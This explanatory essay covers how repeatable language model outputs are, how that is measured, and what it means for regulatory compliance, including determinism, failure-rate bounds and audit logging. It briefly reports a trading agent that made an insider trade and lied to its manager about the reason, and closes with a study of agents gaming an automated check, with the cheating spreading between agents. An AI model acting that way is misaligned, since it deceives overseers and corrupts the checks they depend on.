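# Test-Retest Reliability of Language Model Outputs as a Basis for Compliance

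## How a language model's answers vary and how the variation is measured

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Psychologists use it to judge questionnaires and exams. If a pupil sits the same exam twice in a fortnight and gets very different scores, the school can't learn much from either score. Test-retest reliability now also matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice.

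Variation in a model's answers becomes a practical problem when a company has to show that its model is safe or fair. Many tests use single-run evaluation, which means they put each question to the model once and treat the result as the model's behaviour. A run is one complete answer or one complete attempt at a task. If a second run could have gone the other way, it's unclear what the first run proved. It's also unclear whether the variation is a fault or just something to measure and allow for.

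### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Software called the decoder then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

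*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent, meaning a model that can take actions as well as write, with four possible next steps. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. At temperature 0.5, the look-up rises to 86.9% and denial drops to 0.1%. At temperature 2, the look-up falls to 45.3% and denial rises to 7.9%. The scores are the same in all three cases, so changing the temperature alone changes a customer's chance of being denied.

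The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator. The decoder lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number from the generator, and picks the token whose interval contains that number. In the toy example, a draw of 0.70 picks escalation at temperature 1 (its interval runs from 0.637 to 0.839) and the look-up at temperature 0.5. The generator starts from a value called the seed. The same seed gives the same series of draws, so anyone can repeat a sampled answer exactly if the model, input, software and hardware also match.

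A company that rents a model over the internet controls few of those things. Some commercial services offer a seed setting but, as Hydari and Iqbal note, promise only a best effort at repeating the output. Providers may also replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling anyone, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists among the causes of changing answers.

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, but its output still often varies between runs. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, because the load on a server slightly alters the arithmetic. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave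 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a test of wording, but not of facts, would find a difference at that point.

A small difference in wording can matter much more for agents. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that asks for customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but they return different lists of customers, and everything the agent does next depends on that list. Live databases and web pages can also change between runs, even if the random seed is fixed.

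### Repeating and rephrasing a test

A testing guide from National Academies Press describes reliability as "the stability or reproducibility of a test's results". Two of the methods psychologists use to check it apply fairly directly to language models. For test-retest reliability, the same people take the same test twice. For parallel-forms reliability, they take two versions with different questions that should be equally hard and cover the same material.

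Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, defines test-retest reliability for language models as agreement between independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Parallel-forms reliability becomes agreement between rephrasings that should not change the request, such as replacing the answer labels "(A), (B)" with "1., 2.". Lin adds a third check, which was not needed in classical testing, of whether results hold up when the settings or the model version change. According to Lin, retesting is still needed at temperature zero, and so are the other two checks.

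AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement*, a chapter of the professional standards for human testing that the American Educational Research Association helps to publish, counts score differences between alternate forms as error when the forms sample from one domain of similar tasks. It also counts differences between qualified raters as error. For a language model, the rater is the grader, meaning the person, program or second model that classifies each output as acceptable or not. Some of the apparent variation in a model's answers may therefore come from the grader. The alternate forms are different wordings of a prompt, and the rule about them helps only if the wordings mean the same thing.

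Retesting a model also differs from retesting a person in some ways. A person may remember the first test or have slept badly before the second, while a model normally starts each run with no memory of the last one. Repeated runs therefore measure the spread of the model's responses to one input, as Lin points out, and don't show that a trait has lasted over time.

Repeat tests of a language model can also go wrong in a way that has no human equivalent. Some test set-ups store an answer and return the copy when the same question comes in again. This produces perfect agreement but doesn't measure how much the model's answers vary. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, avoided this by giving every repeat a fresh seed. An auditor who sees perfect agreement should probably first ask whether the answers were stored copies.

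People who calibrate instruments also distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, from the French life-sciences university AgroParisTech, describes repeatability conditions as the same procedure, operators, measuring system and place, with the repeats close together in time. Under reproducibility conditions, the places and operators differ. For a language model, the equivalent of reproducibility conditions is testing in another laboratory, or on another computing system running the same model.

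A model's results can be repeatable on one setup without being reproducible on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors could alter the responses significantly. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. So a developer could get nearly the same score on fifty in-house runs of a test, and a supervisor's laboratory could still get a different score from the same model.

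### Stability and validity

Validity is whether a test measures what it should, for example safety in actual use. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos heavy every morning is reliable but inaccurate. Similarly, a model that gives the same dangerous answer in 100 out of 100 runs is reliable but unsafe.

*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports both the agreement between a model's repeated runs and its agreement with human graders. The model graded 435 exam scripts four times. Its marks correlated at 0.991 on average between any two runs. They correlated with the human graders' marks at about 0.96 and differed from them by about two points out of 40. Both results are good, but regrading by the model could not have revealed the two-point difference without human marks for comparison.

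In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models described their own tendencies almost identically from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965, but these descriptions diverged from the models' behavior. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 23 of 31 models repeated their survey answers at least as consistently as people do when surveyed again. The paper calls this consistency "necessary but not sufficient" because a model can answer consistently without answering like a human.

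Reliability is necessary for validity because random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sets out the rule that a measure's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the highest possible correlation is about 0.63, even with a perfect criterion. So a very unstable safety score can't be a good guide to safety in use, though a very stable one isn't necessarily a good guide either.

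This rule applies to the score that the tester reports, which need not come from one run. Suppose a model fails a certain prompt at random one time in ten. Single runs are unpredictable, but the failure rate over a thousand runs will land within about two percentage points of 10% nearly every time. A test can therefore be highly reliable even when the model is unstable. Much of the disagreement over whether to demand stability is about whether a rule should cover the reliability of the test or the stability of the model.

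Some AI researchers use "reliability" to mean being right every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, measure it as the chance of succeeding in every one of several attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as "reproducible success across repeated executions". A psychologist would call an agent that fails the same task every time perfectly reliable, although it is completely unreliable by these definitions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the word more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They also warn that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration and still pursue goals its user never wanted. Anyone told that a product is "reliable" therefore needs to know which meaning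 the seller intended.

### Counting the variation

In a hypothetical safety test, a tester runs each of ten prompts five times, and a grader marks every answer as a pass or a fail. Seven prompts pass all five runs, two pass four, and one passes none.

| Prompts | Runs passed, out of 5 | Result changes between runs | Passes at least once | Passes every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
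| 2 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | No | No | No |
| **All 10** | **43 of 50 runs: mean 86%** | **Flip rate 20%** | **pass@5: 90%** | **pass^5: 70%** |

The flip rate is the share of items whose classified result changes at least once across the runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses it to study whether models consistently refuse harmful requests, labeling each response as refuse, partly comply or comply. Changes of wording don't count unless they change the label. A prompt that gets the same failing label in all five runs doesn't count as a flip either, even though it is the worst result.

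The flip rate depends heavily on how many runs the tester makes. A prompt that a model passes 80% of the time has a 32% chance of showing a flip in two runs, 67% in five and almost 99% in twenty, so a flip rate reported without the number of runs is nearly meaningless. Larsen also defines a more lenient measure, the Safety Stability Index, which is the share of runs that fall under the most common label. It averages 0.96 over the ten prompts. Larsen calls a prompt unstable when its index is below 0.8, and none of the ten meets that definition, although two of them flipped.

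pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. pass@k suits tasks like programming, where one working solution is enough and automatic checks can find it among the failures. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where the hundredth customer deserves the same treatment as the first.

Both are easy to estimate for smaller k from the same data. If a prompt succeeds in c of n runs, its pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. For a prompt that passes four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.6. For the whole table, pass^2 is (7 + 0.6 + 0.6)/10, or 82%. When k = 1, both measures equal the mean pass rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers for often basing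 this pass@1 figure on a single run and rarely reporting how many runs they made.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that estimating pass^5 by raising the mean success rate to the fifth power, instead of repeating the runs, gives too low a figure unless every trial has the same chance of success. For the table, the estimate is 47% and the true figure is 70%, because one prompt accounts for five of the seven failing runs. The same gap appears in real data. Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt. Raising that rate to the eighth power would predict a pass^8 of about 2%, but they measured around 25%, presumably because the model handled some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

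When the grader gives scores instead of passes and fails, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much items differ from one another with how much runs of the same item differ. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses the usual formula, (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W), where B is the mean square between items, W is the residual mean square among runs, and k is the number of runs. An ICC near 1 means that almost all the variation in the data is between items. ICCs vary considerably between models. On one survey item, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found an ICC over ten runs of 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini and about 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

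If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and the runs are treated as interchangeable, the ten prompts have a B of 0.491, a W of 0.040 and an ICC of about 0.69. Removing the prompt that always fails lowers the ICC to roughly zero, because hardly any between-item variation remains. Yet the other nine prompts behave exactly as before, and the model looks better overall. The ICC is therefore a poor measure for a model that passes nearly everything, which is the kind of model a company would want to submit.

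The ICC also depends on whether it describes one run or the average of several. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) reports values of 0.93 to 0.99 for single runs on several of its measures, and above 0.999 for the average of four runs. It argues that the single-run figure is the realistic one for a system that answers once. For the ten prompts, averaging all five runs raises the ICC from 0.69 to 0.92. By a common convention, an ICC above 0.90 is excellent, so a company could describe the same fifty runs as excellent or as fairly ordinary without saying anything false.

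Repeated runs can give different scores even when the ICC is high. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a GPT model scored 996 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. Its single-run ICC was 0.935, but two runs gave the same score only 36% of the time. The differences averaged about a quarter of a point, which is harmless for ranking a class but could decide whether a student right at the pass mark passes.

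### What counts as compliance

For a company bound by a rule or contract, compliance means evidence that a supervisor, court or buyer accepts as showing that the requirement was met. (Safety researchers often use the word to mean nearly the opposite. In Larsen's labels, a model "complies" when it does what a harmful prompt asks.) The company with the ten prompts could truthfully write 90%, 86% or 70% in its file. If the rule requires only that the system pass 80% of a safety test, the first two figures meet it and the third does not.

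People take roughly three positions on how much a language model's answers should be allowed to vary. Some want a regulated system to return the same answer whenever it gets the same input, much as US aviation rules, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Others would accept differing answers but cap the failure rate, the probability that one run produces an unacceptable output. Still others would let answers vary because they see variation as normal and often useful in these models. *Stochastic CHAOS* takes this view furthest, arguing against deterministic output altogether.

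## The case for requiring the same answer every time

The demand for identical answers comes mainly from finance and audit, and it's older than language models. Banks already test the mathematical models they use for pricing and lending, and someone other than the developer has to approve each one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, lists among the assumptions behind this system that an approved version of a model, given the same inputs, does the same thing until a controlled change replaces it. Language models mostly don't behave this way, so a bank that wants to use them must either make them repeatable or drop the assumption.

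Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), who work on financial services at IBM, want to make language model outputs repeatable. In *LLM Output Drift*, they argue that financial decisions must be reproducible when a regulator examines them months or years later. An auditor who asks why a bank refused a loan wants to run the same application through the same system and get the same refusal. The auditor could ask the model for its reasons instead, but Ren and colleagues rank such explanations as the weakest kind of evidence. In one experiment they cite, a trading agent made an insider trade and gave its manager a false reason for it.

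The person who approves a system before use also needs to know what effect a change has had. Suppose a company edits one line of a prompt, reruns its tests and finds that one answer has changed. If answers vary between runs anyway, the edit may not be the cause. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, bases the case for determinism (always getting the same output from the same input) largely on this point. If a system is deterministic, any difference after an edit comes from the edit, so the company can list the affected decisions one by one. Otherwise, it needs repeated runs just to find out whether the edit had any effect. FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in a financial-industry catalogue of AI risks, describes the same problem with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every update.

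Another argument is that like cases should be treated alike. Khatchadourian and Franco give the example of a bank that must show its regulator that identical customer profiles lead to identical credit decisions. It can't show this if two identical applicants might get different answers.

### Identical text, identical decision, identical meaning

"The same answer" can mean identical text, an identical decision or identical meaning. Text is identical if every character matches. A decision is identical if the part that someone acts on, such as "approve" or "refuse", matches, whatever the words around it. Meaning is identical if both answers convey the same information, perhaps in different words.

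A model can fail a test for identical wording and still produce answers with nearly the same meaning. In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the transcripts of 112 role-played conversations between doctors and patients. Each model wrote ten clinical notes per transcript, at temperature zero or as close to deterministic as its settings allowed. The researchers compared every pair of notes from the same transcript. For GPT-4o, the median share of identical pairs was 0%, but the median score for similarity of meaning was 97.5 out of 100. All 12 models scored above 96 for similarity of meaning.

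The similarity score comes from BERTScore, which converts texts into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. It is a fairly blunt tool for medicine, because two notes that differ only in a dose, or in a "no" before "chest pain", would probably still score very high. GPT-4o meets the meaning standard as BERTScore measures it, but a doctor might disagree about some of the notes. Identical text is also weak evidence of quality, because Llama 3.2-1B produced identical text every time and its notes were the least similar to those written by experts.

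For some work, requiring identical text is pointless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero. All were correct and differed only in things like variable names and comments.

Identical decisions can hide differences that an auditor would care about. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each handled 50 compliance alerts and 50 data problems three times. Decisions agreed across runs at rates of 94–95%, but the full sequence of look-ups and other actions, including their inputs and results, agreed at only 45–52%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 decided to escalate all three times, but in one run it had searched the records with a slightly different term and found no history, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

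The arguments for requiring the same answer call for different standards of sameness. Treating like cases alike requires identical decisions, and a useful replay of a decision also requires the evidence behind it to match. Only someone validating the system benefits much from identical text, and mostly as a convenience, because a computer can compare two files character by character, while comparing meanings requires a grader, who can make mistakes.

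### How often models repeat themselves

Khatchadourian and Franco apply the text standard and warn that auditors may reject a system over small edits. They tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three large American banks, summarizing client information in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran every combination of model, task and temperature (0 or 0.2) 16 times, for a total of 480 runs.

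At temperature zero, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B returned identical text every time on all three tasks. On the annual reports, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent in 75% of runs and Mistral Medium in 56%. GPT-OSS-120B was consistent in 12.5% of runs on every task. The paper classes GPT-OSS-120B as "non-compliant" and recommends models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work.

These percentages are based on few runs. The 12.5% is two runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36%. A perfect 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. Still, the gap between the smallest and largest models is much too big to be due to chance.

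The paper's conclusion that size caused the gap is less clear. Qwen ran on a local machine and the other four models on IBM's cloud service, where different models may have had different hardware and traffic. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences early in the working can grow into different chains of thought. In the clinical-note study, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 produced identical pairs 80% of the time and the 8-billion version only 36%. Khatchadourian has since become more cautious, and *DFAH-Bench* does not rank model architectures from its older replay records because the providers, settings and numbers of repeats differed.

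Between December 2024 and February 2025, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran a set of finance and accounting tasks 50 times at temperature zero, with a new seed for each run, and collected over 3.4 million outputs. The tasks covered classification, sentiment, summaries, answers to analysts' questions and earnings predictions. When GPT-4o-mini classified sentences from company reports as forward-looking or not, it gave the same answer in all 50 runs for 96% of sentences. When it sorted sentences from the US Federal Reserve's policy statements into five classes, that figure fell to 56%. Summaries and written answers kept nearly the same meaning, but their lengths varied by 8–15% on average.

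Wang and Wang see these results as mostly reassuring. Combining three to five runs by majority vote removed much of the variation. In simulated research that used the length of the models' summaries, over 97% of the statistical conclusions were still correct. On sentiment, the models were also more consistent than human experts in over half of cases and less consistent in under 9%, so a company could fairly ask why its software must meet a standard that its staff don't. But averaging out errors across thousands of documents helps a researcher, not someone whose single case came out differently on the second run. The models tested were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which are also long out of date.

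Newer models still give different answers to the same request. In October 2026, Suzuki sent 70 requests to seven commercial models, each through two routes (for example, the developer's own service and a cloud company's). Each request asked whether a device's documents met a certain requirement. The model had to answer with a label such as "Satisfied" and quote its evidence. For some of these routes, the table shows how many of the 70 requests gave differing results within five runs on the same day.

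| Model and route | Label differed | Cited passages differed | Full text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

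All 14 commercial routes gave different outputs for at least one repeated request, and 12 changed a label during the two days of testing. Five identical runs are weak evidence of stability, since they only rule out a chance of change above 45% per run. Eight of the routes rejected a temperature of zero, and four more accepted the setting but ignored it. Turning down the models' reasoning made output less stable in seven of the eight routes that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, the number of requests with a changed label rose from 14 to 42.

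### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Computers usually do a language model's arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of the rounding, the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it begins with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. The same thing happens with the other 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

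A language model's token scores come from very long sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides each sum among many cores. Thinking Machines Lab showed that cores finishing in an unpredictable order are not the main cause of variation in a model's outputs, as people often believed. Its engineers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

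To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. The size depends on how many other people are using the service. The server can therefore do the additions for the same question in a different order at a busy time than at a quiet one, which changes the scores very slightly.

Tiny rounding differences usually don't change which token is most likely, so the output stays the same. But they can when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the hypothetical example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A rounding difference can swap the two, and the model then continues from a different word.

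Batch-invariant computation removes this cause by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. Three operations need the change: normalization (which rescales numbers), matrix multiplication, and attention (in which the model weighs up the earlier tokens). Attention is the hardest to change because its sums are split into pieces. With 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might use four pieces of 250, or more or fewer pieces, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, here with a last piece of 232, so the boundaries stay the same. With these changes, the Qwen model that had produced 80 different texts about Richard Feynman produced the same text 1,000 times. That model has 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B, so a large model can be consistent.

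The fix made the server slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Later estimates of the cost vary a lot:

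- *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay on fixed hardware.
- Suzuki's test took 18% longer with batch invariance.
- *GYROval* (2026) puts the loss of throughput (the amount of work done per second) at roughly 33%.
- *LLM-42* (2026) found that throughput fell by 56% when just one of 11 requests in a batch needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower method.

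The slowdown from requiring identical outputs seems to be shrinking, though hardware and workloads differ too much to give a single figure. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast software and controls batch size and shape, which raised throughput by 15–324% over batch-invariant computation.

Besides batch size, the arithmetic can change when a server processes a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored work from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore give a stricter definition. With the model and set-up fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same sampler state (the seed, in effect) must get exactly the same token scores at every position, whatever else the server is doing. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, in four configurations. Three of the four matched in every comparison on Llama 3.1-8B, but all four showed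 mismatches on Gemma3-4B. Different scores don't always lead to different text, but a "deterministic mode" needs testing on the model a company plans to use. Their system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the ordinary modes.

Determinism can extend to a whole working system. Suzuki's system read 337 public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, found the relevant passages and made 776 assessments. The results were identical to the last byte when the run was interrupted, done in a different order, repeated on a later day or moved to a second machine with the same type of GPU. On another type of GPU, 30 of 650 labels changed with the same prompts. A requirement for the same answer every time therefore has to be limited to runs on the same type of GPU.

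Many companies would mind having fewer models to choose from more than they would mind slower ones. Hosted services promise at most a best effort at repeating an output, so a strict rule would exclude the leading commercial models. Companies would have to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. Suzuki accepts this consequence, but it could mean using a weaker model in the areas where mistakes are most serious. Suzuki measured how well the answers repeated but did not measure how often they were right.

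### What a fixed answer leaves untested

Determinism can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt one time in ten. A tester who fixes the seed has a nine in ten chance of getting a harmless answer. Every repeat will then return that same answer, so running the test a thousand times reveals no more than running it once. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic tests underestimate rare but dangerous outputs for this reason.

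A supporter of determinism can correctly reply that if the company also uses that seed in the finished product, the harmful answer will never appear for that exact prompt. But a customer who adds a comma changes the model's calculation slightly, which is in effect a new draw.

*GYROval* cites a warning by the researcher Miller that temperature zero can also make test scores less precise. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 with ordinary sampling and many runs per question. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance rises to 1/4. More runs can't reduce it, so the tester needs about three times as many questions for the same precision.

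These are good objections to testing a model by repeating one fixed run, but they don't rule out requiring determinism. A company can test a model with many different seeds and settings and then release it with one recorded seed. Suzuki similarly argues that a tester can still measure how uncertain a deterministic system's answers are by deliberately varying the configuration.

Updates are a bigger threat to replay. EU rules require manufacturers to keep a medical device's technical documents for at least ten years, or 15 for implants, while providers retire hosted models on a few months' notice. Replay can also fail much sooner. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each item the same label in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels differed between the first day and the second under the same model name, which a company testing on only one day would have missed.

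### Version pinning and logging

The usual way to handle updates is version pinning, which means keeping the exact model, prompt and software until someone approves a change. A company that runs its own model can do this fairly well by storing the model's weights and software with its records, though it still depends on a supply of the same GPUs. A company that rents a model can pin only what the provider lets it pin. Pinning the model's name isn't enough, because the two rows for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the table differ even though Suzuki used the same version and settings through both routes.

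Logging is a different approach, in which the company records what happened instead of relying on being able to reproduce it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that records the model, temperature and seed, and stores a hash of every prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. But by default the tool doesn't keep the full text, and Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a hash can be used to detect a change but not to explain it.

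For agents, Khatchadourian recommends recording every tool the agent used, each request and response, any errors and the final answer. An auditor can then repeat the task with live data or with the stored responses. Stored responses avoid the problem of changing databases, but the auditor needs a rule for handling requests that the agent didn't make the first time.

Logs can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the same steps from the records of repeated runs. The records still agreed perfectly, since they all had the same gap. Agreement between logs is worth little unless something outside the agent, such as the database it searched, confirms that they are complete.

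If the logs are complete, they probably give the auditor of the refused loan most of what matters: the model's input, version and output. They are much less useful to the validator. Suzuki objects that stored outputs can't show that the approved system would still produce them, or which decisions a later change would alter. This is a good reason for a company to want determinism during development, but a weaker one for a regulator to require it of every answer given to a customer.

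Some proposals allow replays to differ a little. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) lets a developer promise full, statistical or no reproducibility. Under the statistical promise, a replay passes if enough of its characters match the original, with a threshold of 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The prose threshold is far too low, because outputs from different providers' models had an average match of 0.114, so a replay on a different model could pass.

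Ren and colleagues suggest that auditors replay a sample of decisions, report how often the replay matches the original, and investigate any mismatches. This seems more workable for rented models because a mismatch doesn't automatically count as a failure. But someone then has to decide how many mismatches are too many, and a rule that allows some no longer requires the same answer every time.

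## The case for limiting how often a model fails

People who would limit the failure rate care about how often a model produces an unacceptable output and how much damage that output does. They don't count a harmless change of wording between runs as a failure. Testers still repeat their runs, but they do it to estimate the failure rate.

A model that gives the same harmful answer every time would pass a rule that requires consistent answers. So would one that refuses every request, which is harmless but useless. A limit on failures rules out the harmful model, but it rules out the useless one only if refusing a reasonable request counts as a failure or the rule also sets a minimum standard of usefulness.

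### Probability and severity

Engineers often define risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues apply this definition to customer-service agents for an airline. GPT-4o checks the record of each task for violations, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check. A violation scores 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, and only the worst one in each task counts. The risk is the share of tasks with a violation, multiplied by the average score of those tasks.

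According to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 12% of tasks with an average severity of 0.67, so its risk was about 0.08. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released about a year later, broke a rule in 3% of tasks with an average severity of 0.25, so its risk was below 0.01. The newer model broke rules a quarter as often, and because its violations were also less severe, its risk was about a tenth as high. The test had only 26 tasks, though, so the newer model's severity score depends on a handful of violations.

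The weights are also debatable, since they make permanently deleting a customer's records only four times as bad as a minor error. Aviation authorities distinguish much more sharply between failures. They aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and set looser targets for less serious ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a model that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm 1% of the time would still have a good average. A separate legal limit for each grade of severity would probably work better than a single limit.

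### How small failure rates add up

If a model fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k uses is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 uses and more than 99% over 500. When p is 0.1%, it's about 10% over 100 uses. People who are trying to get a bad answer can likewise raise their chance of getting one by trying repeatedly.

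A limit on the failure rate per run means little without an estimate of how often people will use the product. Even with a failure rate of one in 100,000, a service that answers a million questions a day would fail about ten times a day.

The formula assumes that every use has the same chance of failing. If a model instead always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred customers with different questions sees a failure. But one customer who asks the same question a hundred times has only a 1% chance of seeing any, because the model either always fails on that question or never does. In both cases, the average is one failure per hundred uses.

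### What a clean test proves

A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have been unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n for large n.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a failure in 100 uses at that rate |
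|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |

The model's failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But five clean runs can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails four times in ten. Even after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be high enough that a customer who uses the product 100 times will probably see it fail. To bring the upper bound on that chance down to 5%, a company needs about 58 clean runs for every use it wants to cover, or over 5,800 runs for 100 uses.

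Rabanser and colleagues suggest writing pass criteria for agents as a share of runs, such as success "on at least 95% of runs". Showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 runs if none fails. A test can still pass with one failure, but one failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The calculation stops working if a company can choose which test to submit. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the company repeats the whole test 20 times, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean result to submit. A supervisor therefore needs to know about every test the company ran.

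The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same few prompts aren't. Three hundred runs of one prompt can show a good deal about that prompt but almost nothing about others. Statisticians adjust for the dependence by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (k − 1) × ICC, where k is the number of runs per prompt. In the earlier example, with ten prompts, five runs each and an ICC of 0.69, the fifty runs provide only as much evidence about other prompts as about 13 independent runs would.

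Agents that work together can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments on agents that could cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests its agents one at a time may therefore badly underestimate how often a team of them will fail.

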